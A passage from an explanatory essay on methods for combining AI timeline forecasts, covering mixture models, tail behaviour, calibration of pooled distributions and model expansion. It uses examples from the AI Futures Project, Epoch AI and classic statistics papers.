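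The components of a mixture can have much in common. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project mixed three versions of the AIFM, giving the most weight to the one based on coding uplift. The versions use different anchors to set the requirement for AC, but the same engine for the growth of effective compute and for AI's contribution to research. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is some evidence that the anchors are reasonable, but little evidence that the engine is, because an error in the engine would move all three dates in the same direction.

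The group had recently corrected an error of that sort in the AIFM's code, which assumed that present progress was only as fast as it would be if humans did all the research. As AI began to speed up research, the code underestimated how fast effective compute was growing, so it attributed too much of the observed progress to each increase in effective compute. When the simulation then ran at the faster, AI-assisted rate, it predicted AC too early.

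The people who choose the parameters can also be a shared input. Each forecaster chose the parameters for all three versions, and the group acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters.

### Epoch AI's combined forecast

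Epoch AI's 2023 review mixed the forecasts of five models and got a median of 2089 for transformative AI. The forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but the review shows the effect of these choices in practice. Epoch's staff justified the mixture with the formula above, treating each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions are correct.

Epoch AI averaged weights supplied by eight staff members, whose weights on bio anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. Mixing the models' published probabilities with the weights of the person most favourable to bio anchors gives a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, while using those of the least favourable person gives 16%. The published mixture gave 27%. Epoch AI described the weights as rough measures of relative trustworthiness, not exact probabilities.

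The components didn't all forecast the same event. One estimated when it would be possible to emulate a whole human brain on a computer, which Epoch AI noted is not necessary for transformative AI. It had only 3% of the weight, so the mismatch had little effect. Some models also gave only a few points on their curves, and Epoch AI filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each. Averaging the published probabilities directly gives 6% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, compared with 8%, 27% and 54% in the review's mixture. The curve fitting probably accounts for most of the difference.

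Quantile averaging would have given the extreme models more influence over the median. A model based on counting research insights had a median after the year 3000 and 3% of the weight. In a mixture, that model can't move the cumulative probability for any year by more than three percentage points, but in an average of medians it adds at least 28 years compared with giving its weight to bio anchors. Even if every model with a median "after 2100" had a median of exactly 2100, the average would be about 2102.

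Epoch AI kept judgment-based forecasts apart from the models and combined them by a different method, the geometric mean of odds. The forecasts came from a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety, and the personal views of Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. The staff reasoned that a model's output holds only if its assumptions do, whereas a person's forecast already accounts for many possible assumptions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, which corresponds to 25%, while an ordinary average of the two forecasts would be 30%.

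The combined judgments gave a median of 2045, with probabilities of 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. An ordinary weighted average gives 24%, 57% and 85%. The choice of method made little difference because the judgments were fairly close, with probabilities by 2050 between 40% and 63%. The five models ranged more widely, from 8% to 47%.

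## How does each approach spread the early and late tails?

Monte Carlo propagation can stretch a tail only as far as the model's equations allow. The time-horizon model that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 is a good example, because it puts the same inputs through three different growth curves. If D is the length of the first doubling (4.5 months at the median) and n is the number of doublings from 15 minutes to the horizon that a Superhuman Coder needs, the wait in months is

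- Superexponential: T = D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1
- Exponential: T = D × n
- Subexponential: T = D × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

The first and last formulas are sums of doubling times that shrink or grow by 10% at each step. All three formulas leave out the speed-up from AI's own research, which the full model adds later. This table gives the months needed for Lifland's median and for both ends of his 80% interval.

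| Required horizon | Doublings | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 37 | 73 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 41 | 104 | 365 |

The two ends of the interval are the same number of doublings from the median, but their distance from it in time depends on the growth curve. Under exponential growth, the distances are equal. Under superexponential growth, the early tail is longer, because the low requirement moves the date 9 months earlier and the high one only 4 months later. Under subexponential growth, the late tail is longer, because the low requirement moves the date 8.5 years earlier and the high one 16.5 years later.

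Sampling the inputs also shows that the late tail depends on the shape of the growth curve. If only the doubling time varies, with Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, the 90th percentile is about 6 years for the superexponential curve, 12 for the exponential and 28 for the subexponential. If the required horizon also varies, independently of the doubling time, the 90th percentiles become 6, 13 and 40 years. A forecaster who was sure of superexponential growth could therefore be uncertain about the required horizon by a factor of 14,400 and still have a 90th percentile of about 6 years.

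### The 45-month ceiling

The superexponential curve has a latest possible date because even infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). Call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by 0.9 removes its first term, so S − 0.9S = 1 and S = 10. The total time is therefore 10D, or 45 months when D is 4.5, and by then the horizon would have passed every possible requirement.

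In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out that this ceiling doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. A Reddit user had tested the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The formula for the horizon fails beyond the ceiling, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

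In response to this kind of test, Lifland said that a forecaster who starts from a much shorter horizon should also think superexponential growth less likely. That is reasonable, but it means that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the weights on the curves.

The ceiling depends on the first doubling time and on the 10% shrinkage. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the doubling time, so the ceiling ran from 25 to 90 months across their 80% interval. They fixed the shrinkage at 10%, which titotal criticised as one of the most influential numbers in the model. At 5% the ceiling would be 90 months, and at 20% it would be 22.5. When Lifland began sampling the shrinkage in May 2025, the median moved by only about a month. Sampling it can still matter for the late tail, because rollouts with a low shrinkage rate have later ceilings, and some of them will finish after dates that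 the 10% curve rules out.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends a ceiling. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by how long tasks take people. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to reach infinity at that amount, which no exponential curve does. This is a good argument that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show where. The 45 months come instead from a measured trend and a guess at the shrinkage.

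Faster-than-exponential growth doesn't always set a latest date, either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes growth that reaches infinity in a finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but never does. For example, suppose the second doubling took 4.5/1.1 months, the third 4.5/1.2, the fourth 4.5/1.3 and so on. The first four doublings would take 15.8 months, compared with 15.5 on the 10% curve, and METR's data are too noisy to tell the two curves apart. The new curve reaches a time horizon of 10 years after 45 months and 1,200 years after 56. It sets no latest date, so it allows a long late tail, which the 10% curve does not.

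### Where a mixture's tail comes from

A mixture can include late dates that the first model's equations exclude, if a rival model allows them. Far enough into the future, most components have almost no probability left, so the mixture's chance of a still later date is roughly the widest component's weight times the chance that component gives. Of the two models compared earlier, the fast one, Model A, gives less than one chance in 10,000 that AC takes more than ten years, while the slow one, Model B, gives 24%. An equal mixture gives 12%, practically all of it from Model B. If Model B had a tenth of the weight, the mixture would give 2.4%.

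Could a forecaster get the same 12% by making Model A's inputs more uncertain? The spread of Model A's log time would have to be about 3.3 times as large. With a median still at 21 months, the 90th percentile would be around 140 months, not far from the mixture's 128. But the 10th percentile would fall from 12 months to 3. The forecaster would then be giving a 10% chance to AC arriving within three months, which Model A and Model B both consider practically impossible. Widening a lognormal input adds as much probability on the fast side as on the slow side, whereas a mixture adds it only where a rival model has it. (A skewed input, with more room for slow doubling times than for fast ones, would avoid the problem, but choosing the skew amounts to deciding how likely a slow rival is.)

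Mixing with a slower model also thins the early tail, but only in proportion to the weights. Model A gives AC about a 10% chance of arriving within a year and Model B gives it almost none, so an equal mixture gives about 5%. Someone preparing for an early arrival can treat this as a lower bound, because an equal mixture keeps at least half of Model A's early probability however slow the rival is.

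The same rule applies to the mixture of growth curves inside Lifland and Jurkovic's model. With Lifland's weights, and the doubling time and requirement sampled as above, about 4% of rollouts take more than 20 years. More than three-quarters of these use the subexponential curve, which has only a tenth of the weight. About 11% of rollouts finish within two years, and around four-fifths of those are superexponential. Dropping the subexponential curve because it is unlikely would hardly change the median but would remove most of the probability beyond 20 years.

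An 80% interval can hide a slow model with less than 10% of the weight, because such a model cannot set the mixture's 90th percentile on its own. Suppose Model A has 95% of the weight and its rival predicts AC in the next century. Adding the rival moves the 90th percentile from 37 months to about 43, and the result would be the same if the rival predicted AC in the next millennium. The mixture's 99th percentile, however, would come entirely from the rival's forecast. A forecaster who takes an unlikely slow model seriously should therefore report the probability that AC arrives after some distant date, as well as the interval.

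A mixture also can't give an outcome more probability than the highest that any of its components gives it. In August 2026, the three AI Futures Project forecasters each ran the AIFM with their own inputs. Lifland and colleagues later estimated from a METR report that overall AI progress had reached 1.7 times its historical rate by November. Kokotajlo's model-based distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than 4% to a speed-up that large by then, so any weighted average of the three would also have given less than 4%. One surprise doesn't prove that a tail is too thin, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. But if the early tail was too thin, only a model with different equations or inputs could have thickened it.

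### A chance that the milestone never arrives

In some models, a milestone may never arrive, and the equations often determine whether that is possible before any inputs are sampled. METR's simpler model limits automation to 100%, which METR chose as a deliberately conservative assumption. In the AIFM, coding automation follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. The AI Futures Project chose a limit above 100% because a limit of exactly 100% would mean that people always remained better than AI at some important coding tasks, which the group considers unrealistic.

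A small change in that limit can have a large effect. If L is the limit and x is ability, measured in the curve's own units from the point where automation is at half its limit, then

automation = L / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and automation reaches 100% when x = −ln(L − 1). For a limit of 105%, that is 3.0 units past the halfway point. For 101% it is 4.6 units, and for 100% it never happens. An input that looks like a detail can therefore turn a late date into no date.

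If a distribution includes a chance q of "never", its cumulative curve levels off at 1 − q instead of 1. This affects the upper percentiles most. The table shows the equal mixture of Models A and B with a chance of "never" added and the rest of the distribution scaled down so the total stays at 1.

| Chance of "never" | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 months | 40 months | 128 months | 59 months |
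| 5% | 14 months | 44 months | 157 months | Infinite |
| 10% | 15 months | 49 months | Never | Infinite |

Even a tiny chance of "never" makes the mean infinite. Simulations usually obscure this by stopping at a cutoff date and recording unfinished rollouts as ending then. With a 5% chance of "never", the mean would be 86 months with a 50-year cutoff and 116 months with a 100-year cutoff, so it would depend heavily on the programmer's choice. The cutoff doesn't affect the median or the 10th percentile, as long as it is later than both.

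Quantile averaging handles "never" badly. If one model's 90th percentile is "never", so is the average, however little weight that model has.

METR's simpler model assumes that full automation never happens, so giving it 20% of the weight in a mixed forecast would put at least a 20% chance on "never". That assumption isn't based on evidence of a permanent obstacle. It would make more sense to mix the models' dates for 99% automation and estimate the last percent separately.

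### Widening by judgment

Forecasters can also change the tails directly, without a second model. In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the AIFM's output in a way that stretched the late tail more than the centre. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, which made the wait to it about 1.6 times as long, counted from the end of 2025. The wait to the median, counted from the same date, became about 1.3 times as long.

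That month, Kokotajlo first moved all the model's dates a year later, which made his median for AC 2030. He then widened the distribution in both directions, giving a 9% chance of a dramatic acceleration by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that no AI would be able to do almost everything by 2050. Both forecasters distrusted the model, but only Kokotajlo treated that as a reason to give more probability to very early dates as well as late ones.

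In August 2026, Halstead cut the probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the probability by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These cuts raised the chance of a wait beyond January 2030 by a third and almost doubled the chance of a wait beyond January 2035. Widening a forecast by judgment in this way can be thought of as mixing in a rival model that nobody has built. Halstead would have got nearly the same result, about 61% and 78%, by giving the model's output seven-eighths of the weight and the other eighth to an unspecified rival in which AC doesn't arrive before 2035.

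This is convenient because a forecaster doesn't have to write equations for an obstacle that no one has identified. But other people can't check the result. Readers who disagree with Halstead's missing eighth have little to examine except Halstead's sense that the model was too confident, whereas they could look for a faulty assumption in Model B.

The forecasters also disagreed about how much widening the same model needed. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's final 80% interval for AC ran from January 2027 to January 2050. The three forecasters' intervals started within five months of each other, but their end dates ranged from 2030 to 2070. Some of that difference came from their inputs and some from judgment. Kokotajlo had made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's because the AIFM's three versions agreed. Those versions share an engine, so their agreement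 was a weak reason to narrow it. Less than three months later, the estimated speed-up fell far out in the early tail of his model's forecast.

### Can a mixture be too wide?

A serious statistical objection to mixing is that it does not preserve calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, the outcome falls below their 10th percentile 10% of the time, below their median half the time, and so on. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* extends the result to whole distributions and shows that the mixture is always too spread out.

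When a calibrated forecaster makes many forecasts, the percentiles at which the outcomes land are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they have a variance of 1/12. A mixture averages cumulative probabilities, so an outcome's percentile in the mixture is the average of its percentiles in the components. When two components give different percentiles, their average is less extreme than at least one of them, and over many forecasts the variance of the averages falls below 1/12. Outcomes therefore land near the middle of the mixture too often and in its tails too rarely.

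Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, worked out how much a mixture of calibrated forecasts overstates uncertainty. To adapt their example to AI timelines, suppose the log of the time until a milestone is the sum of three independent effects (hardware, software and luck), each with a variance of 1. One forecaster knows only the hardware effect and the other only the software effect. Each is calibrated and reports a variance of 2 for the two effects they don't know. Averaging their central estimates captures half of each known effect, so the average's error has a variance of only 1.5. But an equal mixture of their forecasts has an average variance of 2.5, because it adds their disagreement (0.5 on average) to the 2 that each reports. Disagreement therefore lowers the variance of the average's error by 0.5 while raising the mixture's variance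 by 0.5, which makes the mixture's variance too large by 1, or twice the average disagreement.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the same result to forecasts of when an event will happen. Forecasters in other fields have ways to correct the excess spread. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the mixture with a further transformation, and weather forecasters usually estimate the weights from past forecasts and outcomes. Forecasters can't do either for AC, because it will arrive at most once and there are no earlier cases to learn from.

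Knüppel and Krüger propose a simpler correction that doesn't need such a record. They shift every component to the same centre before mixing, which removes the disagreement. This did better than an ordinary mixture on inflation forecasts. Applied to the log times of Models A and B, it would give an 80% interval of roughly 23 to 77 months instead of 14 to 128. But the interval would be just as wide in proportion to its centre if the models were a century apart, so for rival timeline models the correction has much the same fault as quantile averaging.

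The main reply to the objection is that the theorem assumes calibrated components, while real ones are often overconfident. *Forecast combinations* cites work by the statistician Stephen Hora showing that a mixture can be better calibrated than its components when they are too narrow, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* gives this as part of the reason mixtures do well in practice. Knüppel and Krüger agree that the extra spread can be desirable in that case.

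The theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, and Models A and B are probably not both calibrated. If two models' 80% intervals each contain the truth 80% of the time, then both contain it at least 60% of the time, and whenever both contain it, they overlap. Model A's interval ends at 37 months and Model B's begins at 44. Two calibrated models could disagree like this occasionally but not most of the time, so the gap is evidence that at least one model's interval is too narrow.

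The equal mixture has the right spread only if the individual models are overconfident. By Knüppel and Krüger's formula, if disagreement this large were typical, the models' squared errors would have to average about 5.4 times their forecast variances, making the typical error about 2.3 times as large as their forecasts imply. This happens if one of the two models is right and each is equally likely to be the right one, because the right model's errors match its forecast spread while the wrong model's are far larger. So the objection applies to models that are each partly right, and much less to models whose assumptions can't both be true.

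Published timeline models are usually somewhere in between, but their ranges have shown signs of being too narrow. When Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon model came out in April 2025, its 80% interval ended in 2039. A month later, after Lifland changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research and made several fixed inputs uncertain, the interval ended in 2052.

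## Where does a parameter end and a model begin?

In April 2025, the rate at which each doubling shrinks under superexponential growth was a constant in the program, 10%, and so part of the model's structure. In May, Lifland made this and other fixed inputs uncertain. The rate became a parameter, and the simulation drew a new value for it in each rollout.

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a model into structural assumptions and parameters, but notes that modellers can often divide the same model in more than one way. One of Draper's examples is Darwin's data on the heights of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. In 1935 the statistician R. A. Fisher assumed that the height differences followed a bell curve. In 1962 George Box and George Tiao instead used a family of symmetric curves indexed by a number α. The curve is flat at α = −1, a bell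 at 0 and sharply peaked at 1. Fisher's analysis is the same as theirs with all the probability on α = 0.

Any structural assumption can be rewritten like this, as a parameter that the modeller has fixed at one value. For the same reason, a forecaster can treat the choice of model as one more random input.

Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, point out that a model's inputs may themselves be forecasts from other models. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that making a Superhuman Coder fast and cheap enough would take 4 months, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30. They forecast the gap from past falls in AI prices, which gave 6.9 months, and then cut the result by nearly half. The estimate appears as a single parameter in the time-horizon model, but it depends on a price trend that could have a different shape.

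So there is no formal line between a parameter and a model. Forecasters still have to decide whether to add a rival assumption to an existing model or build a separate one, and four questions help:

- Can some value of an existing parameter reproduce the rival's whole forecast, not just one date?
- Do the other parameters keep their meaning when this one changes?
- Do the alternatives fall in order on a scale, with sensible values in between?
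- Do the alternatives need different data?

This table applies the questions to four cases.

| | Growth-shape switch | Continuous change in doubling times | Biological anchors | Three AC anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one parameter reproduce the alternatives? | Yes, with three values of a ratio | Yes, unless the change starts partway | Yes, through required compute | Yes, through the effective compute AC requires |
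| Do other parameters keep their meaning? | The required horizon may not | The required horizon may not | Yes | Mostly |
| Do the alternatives fall in order? | Yes | Yes | Only their estimates do | Only their estimates do |
| Do they need different data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### The growth-shape switch as a hidden mixture

Lifland and Jurkovic's three growth curves look like three structures, but one formula covers them all. Let r be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

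T = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

or simply D × n when r = 1. Setting r to 0.9, 1 or 1.1 gives the superexponential, exponential and subexponential curves. The switch between them is therefore a parameter with three permitted values, and Lifland's mixture weights of 45%, 45% and 10% are its probability distribution.

Because the three values lie on a scale, a forecaster could let r vary continuously, but that would change the forecast. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a required horizon of 10 years, the switch can give only 37, 73 or 168 months. If the forecaster instead draws r from a bell curve with the same mean (0.965) and standard deviation (0.065) as Lifland's three values, the median falls from 73 months to 57. The chance of a wait of 168 months or more falls from 10% to 2%, because the bell curve rarely gives a value of r at which each doubling takes at least 10% longer than the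 last.

Lifland's May 2025 revision made the switch harder to reproduce with one number, because growth could now start steady and become superexponential later, with a probability that rose with the time horizon. Only about a quarter of rollouts of the revised time-horizon model were superexponential from the start.

A constant r can't reproduce this. Suppose doublings take 4.5 months each until the time horizon reaches one month, after which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon reaches 10 years after 63 months, as it also does with a constant r of 0.98. But if the required horizon is 1,200 years, the curve with delayed shrinking takes 73 months and the constant-r curve takes 84. However long the required horizon, the delayed curve can never take more than 83 months, while the limit for the constant-r curve is 225 months. To include both curves in one model,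 a forecaster would need a second parameter, for the horizon at which doubling times start to shrink.

### When the required horizon changes its meaning

The AIFM replaced the switch with a continuous parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, measured in effective compute instead of months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried setting it to give a purely exponential trend. With all his other parameters fixed, this delayed the predicted date of AC by five years. But he wasn't sure he should keep the others fixed, because the exponential trend also changed how he interpreted the required horizon.

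Kokotajlo usually interprets a horizon of X to mean that people are the better choice for coding tasks much longer than X, and the AI is the better choice for tasks much shorter than X. He also thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which on this interpretation means an infinite horizon. To accept an exponential trend as well, he would need to define the horizon differently, and the length required for AC could then be very different.

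Lifland's April 2025 estimates of the horizon required for a Superhuman Coder vary widely with the tasks and how people are timed on them. He estimated 6 months for real work tasks, timed with the best people working under strong incentives, and 10 years for an extrapolation of METR's tasks, timed the way METR times people. Both numbers are a "required horizon", but the second is 20 times the first, which is 4.3 doublings or about 19 months of steady growth.

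In a model with a continuous r, the most important boundary between models may fall partway along a parameter's range. Moving r from 0.88 to 0.95 changes how fast the horizon grows but not what it means. If r rises from 0.95 to 1, however, there is no longer a point at which the horizon becomes infinite, so a forecaster who thinks like Kokotajlo has to reconsider what the horizon measures. That forecaster should draw r first, then draw the required horizon from one distribution if r is below 1 and from another if it is 1 or more. A mixture works the same way, because each component can have its own distribution for the same input.

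Draper raises a related condition, that the quantity being estimated must mean the same thing in every version of the model. Box and Tiao wanted to estimate the centre of the height differences, so every curve in their family had to be symmetric. In a lopsided curve the mean, median and peak differ, so "the centre" would no longer mean the same thing for every α. Draper adds that predictions escape this problem because the future event is the same in every version, and this holds for the date of AC. Timeline forecasters have the problem with their inputs instead, because they set many of them by judgment and can't sensibly give a range for a number without knowing what it measures.

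### Several hypotheses about one input

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020, also contains a mixture. According to Epoch AI's summary, its anchors include the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, the computation evolution needed to produce the brain, and the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted these anchors to get one distribution for the compute required, then combined it with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets.

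A forecaster can reproduce any single anchor by changing the required compute. The price of hardware means the same thing whichever anchor is right. By these two tests, the anchors are alternative values of one parameter and don't need separate models.

Yet the hypotheses don't lie on a scale, even though their estimates do. Someone who thinks that either the lowest lifetime estimate or the highest evolution estimate is right has no particular reason to expect 10³⁸ operations, the midpoint between them on a logarithmic scale. A distribution with two separate peaks would represent that view better than a bell curve centred on the midpoint.

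The anchors also depend on different evidence. If neuroscientists discovered that the brain does ten times as much computation as they had thought, the lifetime estimate would rise tenfold, but the evolution estimate might not change. A forecaster who had merged the anchors into one smooth curve would not know which part of it to shift. This is a reason to record which hypothesis each rollout used, even when all the rollouts come from one program.

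The AI Futures Project's three anchors for AC work in much the same way. The part of the AIFM that turns AI ability into coding uplift has three settings. Present uplift fixes one, an assumption about the distribution of coding-task difficulty fixes another, and the third is the level of ability at which AIs alone can do all the coding. In the time-horizon and revenue versions, the forecasters choose a horizon or an annual revenue that corresponds to AC and extrapolate the trend to find that level. In the uplift version, they enter the growth rate of uplift, and the model calculates the level from it.

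All three versions therefore supply the same missing number, the effective compute that AC requires, and the same engine turns it into a date. Most of the other inputs mean the same thing in each version. One exception is the doubling time of uplift, which is an input in the uplift version and a result in the other two. The versions also use different evidence: staff surveys and experiments for uplift, timed tasks for the horizon, and company accounts for revenue. It makes sense to treat them as three estimates of one parameter. METR's simpler timelines model, whose equations never allow full automation, is a separate model by the same tests.

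The classification affects the forecast when a forecaster gives every model equal weight. Suppose Model A, the fast model from the earlier examples, comes in three versions with different anchors but nearly identical forecasts, while the slow Model B comes in one. Counting these as four equally weighted models reduces Model B's share from a half to a quarter and the chance that AC takes more than ten years from 12% to 6%, although nobody has learned anything new about either model. To avoid this, a forecaster can first divide the weight between engines, then divide each engine's share among its anchors.

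The statistician John Tukey made a similar objection in the discussion printed with Draper's paper. He imagined one model that gives a wide range and either 3 or 12 models that give narrow ones, all consistent with the data. Averaging would produce a much narrower result with 12 narrow models than with 3, which Tukey thought quite wrong, since the wide model might still be closest to the truth. He proposed discarding the models that don't fit the data and using the most cautious of the rest. That suits a problem where caution means the widest range, but it is less useful to someone who needs the probability that AC arrives before 2028, because a list of acceptable models doesn't provide one.

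### Making the model bigger

Draper's method of model expansion enlarges a single structure where its assumptions are most doubtful. An alternative is worth adding if it is plausible given the data and its predictions differ substantially from those of the alternatives already in the model. The expansion can be discrete, like the growth-shape switch, or continuous, like a freely varying r. Draper often prefers a continuous expansion because it also covers the cases between the listed alternatives.

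Draper's analysis of the *Challenger* space shuttle accident shows a case where expansion is needed. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers had data from 23 earlier flights, none colder than 53 °F, and a forecast of 31 °F. They needed to know how likely the cold was to damage the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. Draper compared six formulas relating damage to temperature and, in one case, to the pressure of a leak test. The data almost ruled out the formula in which temperature had no effect. The other five fitted the earlier flights well and gave nearly the same results at those temperatures, but at 31 °F their average estimates of the chance of damage to a given joint ranged from 54% to 97%. Draper found that replacing the list with a continuous family of formulas gave similar results.

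Forecasters extrapolating time horizons face much the same difficulty, since several values of r can fit the horizons measured so far.

A continuous parameter also lets new data move the forecast gradually. Suppose each doubling really takes 5% less time than the last, so that the horizon reaches 10 years after 51 months. As evidence accumulated, a continuous r would settle near 0.95, while a switch between 0.9 and 1 would eventually put nearly all its weight on one of them and forecast 37 or 73 months with too much confidence. Draper describes a similar problem in medical research, where analysts pooling several studies often test whether the treatment's true effect varies between them, and assume no variation if the test finds none. Estimating the amount of variation gives more accurate and better calibrated results than letting the test decide whether there is any.

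Expansion also makes assumptions visible. Anyone can open the AIFM's website, change how much easier each doubling gets and see what happens to the date. When that number was a constant in Lifland and Jurkovic's code, readers had to edit the program to change it.

Once a model's assumptions are explicit, data can be used to update them. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model, included in Epoch AI's review, treats AI research as a series of attempts that have all failed so far. If p is the chance of success on the first attempt, a common rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(n + 1/p) after n failures. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal trust in two versions of this rule, one with p = 1/2 and the other with p = 1/100. The versions could pass for rival models, but they differ only in the value of one parameter. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures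 by 2020. The probability of that record is 1.5% under the first version and 61% under the second, so the forecaster's trust in the first should fall from 50% to about 2.5%.

### Priors that no one can defend

Every expansion needs a probability distribution for the new parameter, and often there is little to base one on. In the discussion of Draper's paper, the statistician David Cox described a 1988 report on the future incidence of AIDS in England and Wales. The report showed the results of 11 models, with two pages on their strengths and weaknesses. Cox did not think a combined probability distribution would have improved the report. He asked where the prior probabilities would have come from, and worried about "bogus quantification".

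The same worry applies to r. Lifland and Jurkovic gave reasons to think doublings might get shorter, including a faster trend since 2024, but those reasons don't determine whether r is 0.9 or 0.97. A continuous distribution requires even more detail than a switch, and the detail matters. In the earlier example, the bell curve and the switch had the same mean and standard deviation but gave very different probabilities for the longest waits. Cox's approach of showing the models side by side avoids false precision but leaves the weighting to readers, who usually know less than the forecaster. A reasonable compromise is to publish the forecast for each value of r as well as the combined result, so that readers who reject the weights can apply their own. Draper likewise wanted readers to see each structure's results and probability.

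A continuous parameter can also be the wrong choice when one value is special. Andrew Grieve, a statistician in the pharmaceutical industry, gave the example of trials in which each patient takes two treatments in turn. If the first treatment has no lingering effect, researchers can compare each patient's two results. If they allow for a lingering effect of any size, that comparison no longer isolates the treatment's effect. By Grieve's formulas, allowing for it makes the variance of the estimate ten times as large when a patient's two results have a correlation of 0.8. If there is good reason to think the lingering effect is exactly zero, the analysis should give zero its own probability.

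For time horizons, the special value would be r = 1. If a forecaster thinks something specific keeps growth steady, such as companies increasing their spending at a constant rate, the best distribution would combine a lump of probability at exactly 1 with a continuous spread around it. A forecaster who sees steady growth only as a convenient approximation doesn't need the lump.

The amount of evidence also affects how finely to divide the alternatives. David Spiegelhalter, who opened the discussion of Draper's paper, suggested that a few distinct models are enough for small samples and that larger samples call for finer gradations. The time-horizon data can barely separate r = 0.9 from r = 1 at present, so a dozen values in between would add little that could be tested against the data. They could still change the forecast, as the bell curve did, but the change would come from the forecaster's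 judgment.

### Structures that nobody has written down

Expansion can't continue until it includes every possible model. Draper illustrates this with a sequence of ten yes-or-no observations. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a completely general model has 1,023 free probabilities, and ten observations are far too few to estimate them. Assuming that the observations are independent and have the same probability of being "yes" reduces the 1,023 free probabilities to one. Every usable model rules out most possibilities in this way, and no amount of data can restore an alternative that started with zero probability.

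Draper considers reserving some probability for "other", but finds no way to decide how much to reserve or which outcomes it should go to. In Draper's example, someone forecasting oil prices several years before the 1973 oil embargo would have had little basis for giving the embargo a probability. Halstead faced the same problem in August 2026, when he lowered the AIFM's probabilities of AC partly because of factors he couldn't identify.

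Some missing structures are easier to find than others, but someone has to look for them. A modeller with experience in health economics complained that forecasters of AI risk put far more work into parameters than into structure. They had surveys, prediction markets and biological anchors for estimating inputs, but the modeller could find only one published structure for the risk itself, Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe.

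Carlsmith's model doesn't track when each step happens. The modeller added dates, so that catastrophe occurred only if its steps were completed before the discovery of a reliable way to align AI with human intentions and before any unrelated disaster. With inputs from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, this lowered the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe through loss of control from 9.8% to 6.7%. The survey's median date for alignment was 2060, a few years after its median for catastrophe. A calculation using only the medians would therefore always put alignment too late, but the program drew dates at random, so alignment sometimes came first.

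The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the new structure assumes that a single discovery would remove the risk completely. But the example supports the complaint, because nobody could have found this effect by varying Carlsmith's inputs, none of which was the date of that discovery. The complaint fits recent timeline models less well, because the AI Futures Project rebuilt its equations in December 2025 and added two new anchors in August 2026.

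### A term for the model's own error

Forecasters can also allow for missing structure without describing it. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed a method for complex simulations, which they illustrated with data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Russia. The usual practice was to adjust a simulation's parameters until it fitted the observations, and then to predict as if the fitted values were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan keep the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and also correct for discrepancy, the gap between the model and reality that would remain even with the best parameter values. In simplified form,

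observation = model at its best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement error

For a timeline model, a forecaster can conveniently apply the discrepancy to the logarithm of the waiting time. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the true wait is between half and twice what Model A would give with perfect inputs. Model A's 80% interval then widens from 12–37 months to about 8–51. The forecaster can also centre the discrepancy on a later date. In effect, Lifland did this by hand when he moved the AIFM's dates later to allow for its unknown flaws.

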